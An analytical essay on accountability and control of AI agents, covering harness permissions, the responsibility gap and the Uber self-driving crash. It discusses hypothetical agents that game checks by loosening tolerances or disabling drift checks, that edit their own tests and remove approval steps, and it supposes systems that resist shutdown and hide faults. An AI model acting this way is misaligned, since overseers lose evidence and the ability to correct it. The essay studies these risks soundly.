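# Who Answers for an AI Agent, and Who Can Stop It: Agency, Accountability and Control

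## Acting, answering for an act, and being stopped

An AI agent, or agentic AI system, is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with limited human involvement. Organisations now give agents work that employees used to do, from changing code to making payments. Unlike an employee, who may have to explain bad work to a superior and may be dismissed for it, an agent has no job to lose. This raises the question of who should answer for what an agent does, and who may stop one that is doing harm.

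Nathan DeBardeleben, in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), gives the ordinary example of an agent at a scientific computing centre that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent can read the error logs, change the run's settings and resubmit the job. Suppose that a physical instability caused the failure, and that it first showed up as a drift in some quantity that ought to stay constant, such as total energy. The agent could make the job finish by adding artificial damping, which smooths the instability away, by loosening the convergence tolerance, which is the size of error the program will accept in its answer, or by switching off the check that showed the drift. In each case the job completes and the agent has carried out its instruction, but the scientists have lost the evidence that something was wrong.

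The example is hypothetical, but Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied a related weakness, in which agents submit wrong code after it has passed their own checks. They had agents write and test code for finite element analysis, a standard method for computing how structures deform under load, then analysed 249 runs that ended in wrong code. In 73% of these, the agent's tests covered too little, and in 28.5% the tests shared an error with the code they were meant to check. Both failings let a wrong result pass for a finished one, even if the agent did not mean to deceive. Neither is the same as loosening a check to get a job through, and because the sample included only failures, it does not show how common these problems are in agents' work generally.

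### The model, the harness and the people around them

The model could not have loosened the tolerance on its own, because a language model only takes in text and puts out text, and cannot submit anything to a supercomputer. A second program has to repeatedly call the model, turn its output into commands, run them and feed back the results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) calls this program the harness. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where an agent system consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

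The harness also holds the agent's permissions, which matter a good deal in deciding who answers for what. Gertler and colleagues distinguish permissions from sandboxing. Sandboxing sets a technical boundary around what the agent's processes can reach, while permissions determine which actions inside that boundary the agent may take without asking. Either can fail without the other. For example, an agent that never leaves its sandbox can still destroy the files inside it. At the computing centre, one harness might let the agent change tolerances freely, and another might hold every such change until a scientist approves it. With the same model in both, only the first harness would let the bad run go through without a scientist seeing it.

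The thing that acts is the model and the harness together, as a benchmark comparison cited by Gertler and colleagues suggests. With the same model and tasks, changing the harness raised the number of programming problems solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. The boundary between the two parts can also move, because some coding agents now write parts of their own harness. Such an agent could in principle edit the test used to judge its work and then remove the approval step that would have exposed the edit.

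An agent in this sense has agency, meaning that it selects and carries out actions toward a goal. Having agency doesn't imply consciousness or moral standing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the human user's "goal autonomy", the choice of what to pursue, from the agent's "solution autonomy", the choice of how to pursue it. The scientist wanted a finished run, and the agent chose the tolerance as the way to get it.

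Several parties are involved in such a system. The developer builds and trains the model. The deployer, here the computing centre, adapts it and puts it into service. The user, here the scientist, gives it tasks. An infrastructure provider supplies the machines everything runs on. One organisation may fill more than one of these roles. Reed and colleagues add the recipient, someone who is affected by the agent's action but had no part in it, such as an engineer who later relies on the simulation.

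Each of them has only partial knowledge. A developer knows the common failures of its model but not how people will use it, and a user who knows the use may never have heard of those failures. Deployers tailor the system to the setting where harm occurs, but Reed and colleagues observe that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Formal ownership does not solve this problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from computing power up to the records of its conduct, with different parties holding rights in each. On that account, recording a company as the owner of the finished system does not make it responsible for layers it cannot control.

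The EU's AI Act uses some of these words differently. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which draws on the Act's text, a "provider" develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses a system "under its authority". An employer that runs a hiring tool on applicants is therefore a deployer under the Act, but Reed and colleagues would call it a user.

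### What it takes to hold someone to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question the actor and judge its answers. The actor may face consequences, such as a fine, the loss of office or bad press. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, developed this much-used definition to help establish whether European officials answered to anyone.

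Bovens considers the possibility of a sanction essential, even if nobody ends up imposing one, because it separates being held to account from merely passing on information. Some scholars would do without this element. Ancient Athens shows the whole relationship in one institution. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes how elected officials there had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. An official who lost could face a jury, and then exile or death.

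If someone asks the computing agent why the tolerance changed, it will produce an answer, so it can partly give an account of what it did. The answer is weak evidence because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a model's stated reasons have no necessary connection with how it arrived at its output. A good log would help with that. Making the agent face consequences is harder. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), which applies Bovens's definition to AI, states that nobody can sue an AI system, punish it or make it feel remorse. It adds that answering for conduct is a role that institutions confer, much as company law makes someone a director, and that they confer it on those they expect to be able to perform it.

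Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability, and the rest of the argument depends on keeping them apart.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone is a fitting target of praise or blame. A person can be answerable, meaning open to a demand for explanation, without deserving blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. The scientist might justify the looser tolerance by showing that it was harmless for this problem. Or she might admit that it was a mistake but offer an excuse, for instance that the centre had assured users that agents could not change tolerances. If she has neither a justification nor an excuse, she is open to blame. Some philosophers also hold that machines can cause harms for which no person is a fair target of blame, which they call a responsibility gap.

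Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or suffer a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to makers of defective software. A court could therefore order a company to pay without blaming anyone who works there.

Alignment means training a system to behave as its makers intend. A well-aligned agent might never change the tolerance, which would be very valuable, but alignment would not settle who has to explain the change, and to whom, if the agent ever did make one. DeBardeleben compares alignment to moral upbringing. Societies have never relied on upbringing alone. They also investigate conduct and take authority away from people who misuse it.

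### The accountability asymmetry

Suppose first that the scientist herself loosens the check to make a run look successful. Her institution can investigate, discipline her or withdraw her access to the machine. She knows this beforehand, so the prospect of losing her position weighs on her decision. Bovens describes the same effect among officials, many of whom anticipate a forum's disapproval and adjust their policies to avoid it. The pressure is often weak, as DeBardeleben concedes, and it is not always fair.

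Now suppose the agent makes the same change, and people find out and investigate. They may tighten its permissions, ask the developer to retrain the model, or shut the whole system down. These measures are useful, but they alter an artefact and take nothing from the agent that it had been trying to keep. The scientist, the centre or the developer bears the embarrassment, the wasted computing time and perhaps the legal bill, though none of them selected the action. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch the accountability asymmetry, in which one component chooses and the people and organisations around it bear the consequences.

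Penalties in training do not remove the asymmetry between an agent and a human researcher. A developer can mark a model down, over many trial runs, each time it hides a failed check, and the trained model may then hide fewer of them than an anxious junior researcher would. But the asymmetry does not depend on who behaves better. The penalties are applied before the agent starts the job, and although they leave it with a disposition, it has no position of its own to lose when it chooses a tolerance.

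The scientist differs from the agent in having a future that the outcome can damage, however well either of them predicts. An agent must foresee consequences to plan at all, and one that could not tell how a setting affects a simulation's stability would be useless for the rescue. But an agent might correctly predict that a looser tolerance will hide a modelling error and choose it anyway, if the deployment rewards finished jobs strongly enough. DeBardeleben notes that better prediction can make matters worse when the objective is wrong, because it helps a system find cleaner shortcuts.

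A more serious challenge is that AI systems might come to have such a future. DeBardeleben allows that a later system could develop a lasting interest in its own operation or reputation, and that penalties might then deter it. He replies first that most deployed systems have no durable preferences about themselves, and that a model often keeps no memory between calls unless developers build it in. This describes present engineering and could go out of date. His second reply, that a system with something to lose has a reason to resist shutdown and conceal its faults, would still hold. Employees hide mistakes for the same reason, and an employer who wanted to deter an agent with threats would be deliberately introducing that problem into software.

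Cranefield and Oren are more hopeful that machines can take part in accountability. They want to design software agents that can give accounts and demand them from one another, and they expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it might face sanctions. In their imaginary example, a supply robot arrives hours late after an earthquake, and a human operator asks the robots why. The answers lead the operator to find and change a rule about out-of-date maps. The example illustrates well how giving accounts helps an organisation learn. But every remedy is a new instruction, a repair or an extra delivery, and no robot loses anything. The example therefore supports explanation and correction by machines, but gives no reason to revise DeBardeleben's view of deterrence.

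The simplest objection is that none of this is new. People hold the manufacturer and the airline to account for what an autopilot does, and could treat AI agents the same way. DeBardeleben accepts most of this and does not want to shift blame onto the model, but he worries about timing. The threat of a lawsuit gives the computing centre a reason to be careful, yet it affects the agent only through controls the centre has already put in place. He therefore wants the process that proposes an action never to be its sole approver. Without such controls, liability determines who pays for the ruined simulation but does not prevent the loss.

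### Stopping, and the five questions

Holding someone to account is one way of controlling them. Bovens notes that there are others, such as direct orders, that require no explanation from the person controlled. Stopping a system is one of these, since a technician can cancel a job without judging anyone. The power to stop a system is worth examining separately from the duty to answer for what it does, because different people may hold them.

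Stopping an agent can also be complicated. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop is an institutional practice, which needs rules about who may order it, on what evidence, and when the activity may resume. Control of an agent is spread over many parties, and a halt at one point can leave the activity running at another. If the technician cancels the job, the agent may submit it again. If she shuts down the agent, the jobs already in the queue may still run. The developer could cut off access to the model, but that might also halt other customers' work.

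Five questions separate these matters, and they apply to any case in which an agent does harm or comes close to it.

1. Who acted? The agent chose the tolerance, but the scientist chose the goal, and someone at the centre let the agent change such settings without approval.
2. Who could be identified? Records may link an action to an agent, and the agent to a person or a company, or the trail may give out. Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident in which the AI agent was the only actor that anyone could identify.
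3. Who bore the consequences? This covers the people whom the act harmed as well as those who paid, lost a position or had to explain themselves afterwards. They are often different people.
4. Who could stop the system? The technician may be able to kill any process on the machine and have no authority over this project. The project's leader may have the authority and be asleep.
5. On what terms could it restart? The centre would have to decide whether to go back to a copy of the simulation saved before the tolerance changed, whether the agent may touch tolerances again, and whose word is enough to switch it back on.

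## The argument that no one is responsible for what a machine does

The agent at the computing centre acted when it loosened a tolerance, but nobody could hold it accountable for the ruined simulation. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody, human or machine, is responsible for certain harms. They assume that something can act without being responsible for what it does, which is disputed.

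### Whether a thing can act without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, hold that a machine can do wrong without being responsible for it. They define an agent as anything that reacts to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to look at. The observer also sets a threshold on those features. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. At the computing centre the threshold might be the largest acceptable drift in total energy, and an agent that hid a larger drift would have done something bad. An agent can be good or evil in this sense without having free will or mental states, and without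 being responsible for what it does. Animals and organisations can be moral agents in the same sense.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* disputes this for agents that run on a fixed table of rules. A user sees only the agent's behaviour, but the designer can see the table and knows that the agent cannot alter it. The paper argues that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. This argument is harder to apply to a deployed language model. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, usually stay fixed while it works, so in one sense it also runs on a table it cannot alter. But its designer cannot work out from the weights what the model will do next, and so knows much less about it than the designer of a table of rules would.

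Other critics object to the word "agent" itself. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, borrow a definition from linguistic anthropology that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent's conduct, and that the agent has rights and duties. They compared six definitions of an agent from mid-1990s AI research. All six included some flexibility, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any accountability, in the form of an expectation that an agent would return a favour. Timaite and Castelle conclude that agency is something people attribute to one another in social life, so it makes no sense to describe a model as having more or less of it. They add that firms have something to gain from calling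 a product an agent, because doing so can shift blame from the company to the software.

The disagreement is partly about words. If "agent" means only someone whom others can call to account, the program at the computing centre needs a different name, but it was still the program, not the scientist, that selected the tolerance. The warning about firms applies under either definition, since a company can use its software to avoid responsibility whether or not it calls the software an agent.

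Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that better language models still would not be responsible for their outputs. On this view, making a commitment means taking part in a practice where others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions and withdraw one's standing. A model's outputs enter human conversations, but only the people in them judge whether an output is correct and bear responsibility for relying on it. This standing is a social position, so no test of a model's abilities could show that the model has it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position, which is a large concession because institutions have already given one to another kind of artificial entity, the corporation.

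### The comparison with corporations

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) uses the corporation as a model for thinking about AI. List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states representing how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Economists explain the behaviour of firms in these terms. A firm can even reach a conclusion that none of its directors holds. Suppose a ship may sail only if its hull, crew and cargo are all safe, and three directors vote on each separately. One thinks only the hull is unsafe, another only the crew, and the third only the cargo. Each item passes by two votes to one, so the company concludes that the ship is safe, though every director believes it is not. List cites formal results about such cases to show that a group's responsibility may not reduce to that of its members.

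The passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts found no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible, with its assets or its operating permission at stake, might have made up the shortfall.

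AI systems could create a similar shortfall. People make up a company, but they only build and run an AI system, so List considers the system's actions to be, if anything, more separate from theirs than a company's are from its members'. Similarly, parents shape a child but do not normally answer for what the adult does. People are responsible for a system's conduct only so far as they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it, and the total blame they deserve may be less than a human would have deserved for the same act.

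When no person is responsible for some of what a machine does, the machine is not responsible by default, just as a hurricane is not responsible for the damage it causes. According to List, an entity can be held responsible if it meets three conditions: it can judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, it has the information to make them, and it has control over what it chooses. Well-organised companies can meet these conditions, since they have compliance departments and ethics committees that outsiders can argue with. List sees no reason why software could not meet them one day, and proposes that regulators license autonomous AI for high-stakes settings only if the system meets them or legal representatives take full responsibility for it.

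In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that corporations and AI agents differ too much for one to serve as a model for the other. One difference is that a company acts through people, whom a court can question and sometimes jail. List anticipates a similar objection and replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, by whatever means. That is a fair answer about moral judgement. Language models can now discuss the ethics of their own choices at length, so List's first condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2021, although a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the choice.

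The comparison is weaker on sanctions. A fined company loses money it would have used for its own purposes. An AI system could meet all three of List's conditions and still have nothing to lose, which is the accountability asymmetry again. List suggests backing the system with assets or insurance, but then the loss falls on the people who put up the money. Legal personality would allow people to sue an AI system, but would not by itself give the system anything it cared about losing. For present systems, then, Floridi and Sanders seem to be right that something can act without being responsible for what it does.

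### The responsibility gap

If a machine is not responsible for what it does, we might look for a person who is. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when the machine can learn, there may be no such person. The argument has four steps.

1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had control over what led to it and could foresee it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot control or foresee everything it does.
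3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So when a learning machine causes a harm that its makers and users could not control or foresee, no one is responsible for that harm.

The claim about makers and users rests on how such machines acquire their behaviour. The programmer of a conventional program writes each instruction and can trace a fault to the line that caused it, but a neural network's behaviour comes out of training, so there is no such line to find. Matthias thought society had to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

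Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom to put on trial when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Sparrow argues that the designers are not responsible for the weapon's choices, because they built it to make its own. The commanding officer ordered its use, but punishing the officer might mean punishing someone for actions "over which they had no control". The machine cannot suffer punishment. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow draws the conclusion that Matthias thought unrealistic: armies should not use such weapons, because for the foreseeable future using them is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who would take the blame.

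Under Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which List adopts, a responsibility gap exists when something that can act, but is not a responsible agent, does a thing for which no one else is fully responsible, and for which a normal human would have been responsible had they done it. Storms and rockfalls also kill people without anyone being responsible, but they do not create a responsibility gap because they cannot act.

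*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility gap. A gap in culpability means nobody deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability means nobody can explain the act to those it affected, and a gap in public accountability means officials cannot explain it to a public forum. A gap in active responsibility means nobody has taken on the duty of preventing harm. Matthias's premises, if true, establish a gap in culpability, but they do not show that nobody can explain what happened or that nobody had a duty to prevent it.

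### Whether the premises hold

The premise about foresight may require that a person foresee the particular act, or only a risk of acts of that kind. People are ordinarily responsible for risks they foresee. If the computing centre knew that agents rewarded for finishing jobs sometimes weaken checks, it knew enough to take precautions, and it is open to blame if it took none. This holds even if it did not know that its agent would loosen this tolerance in this run. List, who believes that responsibility gaps are possible, also denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators.

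The philosophers Peter Königs and Daniel Tigard both resist the alarm about responsibility gaps. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), Königs doubts that the gaps are a real problem because he thinks existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. Tigard proposes a corrective kind of responsibility that looks ahead to putting things right.

Foreseeable risk does not cover every case, however. Any developer knows that something might go wrong, and if that were enough, every accident would be somebody's fault. The risk has to be specific enough for a careful person to guard against it. Some harms are of a kind that no careful developer or user would have expected, and for these the premise still holds.

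Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that even these cases are not responsibility gaps, because the idea of such a gap is incoherent. If somebody was careless, that person is to blame and there is no gap. If everybody took proper care and the machine is not a moral agent, the harm was an accident and no blame is missing. A defender of the idea could reply that, on Himmelreich's definition, the missing blame is the blame a human would have deserved for the same act. But it is not clear why anyone should have to bear blame because a hypothetical human would have deserved it.

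Veluwenkamp and Hindriks see the real defect as a control gap, a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it ought to have. This moves attention from the harm back to the decision to deploy. The centre may not have controlled which tolerance the agent chose, but it did control whether the agent could change tolerances at all and whether someone could halt the job. The second premise is therefore often false of the arrangements that made an agent's actions possible, even though it is true of the individual actions. It comes closest to being fully true where nobody has kept the power to restrict or stop the system.

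People can also take responsibility in advance. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Kevin Baum and colleagues give the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Reviewing each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but she can set its rules, decide which messages it must pass to her, and inspect the logs afterwards. Because she could take precautions, she is answerable for what the agent sends, whether or not she was at fault. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability.

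Suppose a researcher's agent forwards unpublished results to a journalist. She owes her collaborators an explanation even if the rules she gave the agent were reasonable, though the explanation may be that someone else was at fault. If she never told the agent that the results were confidential, the failure was hers. If she did, and the system ignored a clear rule, the developer owes an explanation too. Several people can owe explanations for the same act, and one person's explanation does not reduce what another owes.

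Strict answerability identifies someone who must explain, though not necessarily someone to blame, and it depends on that person having had a real opportunity to take precautions. A user who cannot change an agent's permissions or read its logs has no such opportunity, whatever the terms of service require her to accept. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a direct reply to List, questions his proposal that legal representatives take over responsibility by agreement, since such agreements plausibly fill a gap only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. It also considers List's other option, requiring AI systems to be moral agents, too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality.

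Suppose, finally, that everyone took care and no one is to blame. Danaher, who earlier wrote about plugging this responsibility gap, has since argued that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the person who chooses may carry the burden for years. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare people that. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a hospital system that reallocates ventilators according to its own predictions, overriding the doctors' triage protocol. If two patients need the same ventilator, a doctor might reasonably be glad not to decide. But the family of the patient who dies will still want to know why it happened and who let the system override the protocol. Danaher's argument is a reason to blame people less in such cases, but it doesn't excuse the hospital from explaining what happened.

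### A theorem about shared responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to turn the responsibility gap from a philosophical claim into a mathematical one. They model people and AI agents as a network, with an arrow wherever one participant's output influences another, and look for loops that contain both people and machines. Their hospital example has a loop of three, in which a diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, which informs a physician, who sends updates back to the diagnostic model.

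They measure an agent's autonomy mainly by two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent takes an action its supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the information in the agent's beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs do not reveal. The product of the two is the agent's compound autonomy. The diagnostic model scores 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and the treatment recommender 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The theorem uses the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops, here 0.175.

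For each type of outcome, an accountability scheme gives every participant a share of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga require a legitimate scheme to meet four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only participants who causally affected the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they knew and did.
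- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant gets a share above some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

The model also makes three technical assumptions. First, each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a policy that follows human wishes and a policy of its own. Second, a participant can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it has some causal effect on that outcome. Third, feedback around a loop settles to a single stable result.

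In a loop, the outcome depends on how all the participants react to one another, including an agent that acts on information the others cannot see. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that nobody in the loop can foresee the joint outcome with a probability above 1 minus the compound autonomy. The foreseeability condition limits each participant's share to the same figure. If the loop has *n* participants and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy, the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible once Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is the "accountability horizon", which is about 0.667 for a loop of three.

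| Loop of three participants | Compound autonomy | Largest share for one | Largest total | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.175 | 0.825 | 2.475 | none |
| Trading system | 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | none |
| Same trading system, more autonomous | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

In the last row, the three participants together can take on at most 90% of the responsibility, so at least 10% belongs to nobody. More audits would help only if they made the agent's behaviour easier to predict, which in this model means making the agent less autonomous. The theorem does not apply where there is no loop. In one example, twenty officials and staff review the output of four AI systems without sending anything back in the same decision cycle, and the shares of responsibility can add up to 100% at any level of autonomy.

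### What the theorem depends on

The theorem depends mostly on its foreseeability condition, which expresses the first premise of the gap argument numerically. The condition caps each participant's share of responsibility at how likely the harm seemed to them, which is not how people ordinarily judge risk-taking. A driver who runs a red light, thinking there is a 1% chance of hitting someone, and then hits someone, could bear at most 1% of the responsibility. The same problem arises when several people are involved and no machine is. If three people jointly cause an accident that each thought had a 1% chance of happening, their shares can total at most 3%. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below the threshold by assuming that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1. They base this assumption on a legal test of causation, but a test of who caused a harm cannot show how well anyone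 foresaw it. The theorem therefore does not establish that accountability is safe below the horizon.

The link between autonomy and foresight is also weaker than it looks. The proof goes from a limit on how much information a participant has about the outcome to a limit on how probable the participant could rightly think it, but the second doesn't follow from the first. If a trading loop ends in losses nine times out of ten, almost regardless of what its agents privately believe, everyone involved can foresee losses with a probability of about 0.9, however opaque the agents are. The cap on foresight is therefore better read as a further assumption than as a consequence of autonomy.

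Regulators should be cautious about using the model. Its threshold rises with the number of participants in the loop, from 0.5 for two to 0.9 for ten, because each additional participant can absorb another share. A company could therefore make a very autonomous system look governable by routing its decisions through more people. In practice, spreading a decision among many people tends to make it harder to find anyone who will answer for it.

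The model also allows AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. In the hospital loop, the physician is the only human and can hold at most 82.5%, so at least 17.5% must go to two programs that cannot explain themselves to a court or pay anyone. If only people can be responsible, a loop with one human has a responsibility gap at any level of autonomy above zero, and the theorem's threshold is far too high.

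Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and it behaved as the theorem predicts. They state that this tests only the model's internal consistency. Nobody has yet measured these kinds of autonomy in working systems.

Completeness is the other condition the result depends on, because it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide. Relaxing it raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. If a scheme had to assign only 80% of the responsibility, the threshold for a loop of three would rise to about 0.733, and the more autonomous trading system would pass. A more thorough change would require only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest some Ubuntu and Confucian traditions would. They accept that the impossibility then disappears. The impossibility also doesn't apply to answerability, since the research-group leader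 and the developer can each owe a full explanation of the same message.

Liability law avoids this problem in similar ways. Strict liability needs no proof of fault, so the foreseeability cap does not constrain it. Joint and several liability makes each defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, so the victim can collect from whichever defendant can pay. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite it as a precedent for sharing accountability above the horizon. Sparrow's complaint about the officer is weaker here, because paying compensation is not a conviction, and the company that pays chose to run the system and profits from it. Compensation would not be enough for a war crime, where people want someone to stand trial.

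Another, easier way to make the shares of responsibility add up is for an organisation to keep its autonomous system and name one human overseer as responsible, even if that person did not affect the outcome and could not have foreseen it. Tibebu and Shemtaga include this among the available options, and note that it violates the conditions on both causation and foresight. On paper, such an overseer looks the same as one who could have stopped the system.

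## Self-driving cars: from a blamed safety driver to a suspended fleet

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Just before ten o'clock, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Vasquez could steer and brake, so she had real control over the car and could probably have prevented the death. She is the only person a court convicted over it.

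### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead. Over the next few seconds, the software repeatedly reclassified her.

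| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
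| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |

Uber's software could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also made it discard an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but each time the software reclassified her, it had no record of her movement from which to predict her path.

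The software finally registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so it had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the driver take over, but the car did not signal to the driver when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. By then it was too late to avoid Herzberg, so the car sounded its alarm and hit her at 39 mph.

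The car, a Volvo, also had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its software was driving, because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

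That left Vasquez, whom a camera had recorded looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

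### Who was prosecuted

A prosecutor from Yavapai, another Arizona county, decided whether to charge Uber, because the local prosecutor's office had earlier taken part in a public safety campaign with the company. In March 2019 the prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability", as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the Yavapai office gave no further explanation.

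Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyer asked for six months without supervision and argued that Uber should share the blame. He told the judge that with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

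The NTSB's findings give that argument some support. The agency named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and it seldom looked at the video it had of every driver. When it did check, in the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 drivers using phones despite a ban. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. There is no sign that it ever reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash.

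Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, closed its Tempe operation and laid off its drivers there. No court ever asked the company to explain why it had removed the second person or left the videos unwatched. Of the parties the NTSB named, only Vasquez was criminally prosecuted.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can play a similar role. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame for something they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

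One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the plane was tilted so steeply that the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

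French investigators listed several causes, including the sensors and how the system gave feedback, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish thinks certification encourages this focus. Under US standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

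The operator is not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not see the fault, and months of investigation had traced the accidents to the manufacturer before the public learned of them. Elish expects the crumple zone to appear mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people look for a cause before the investigation is finished. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

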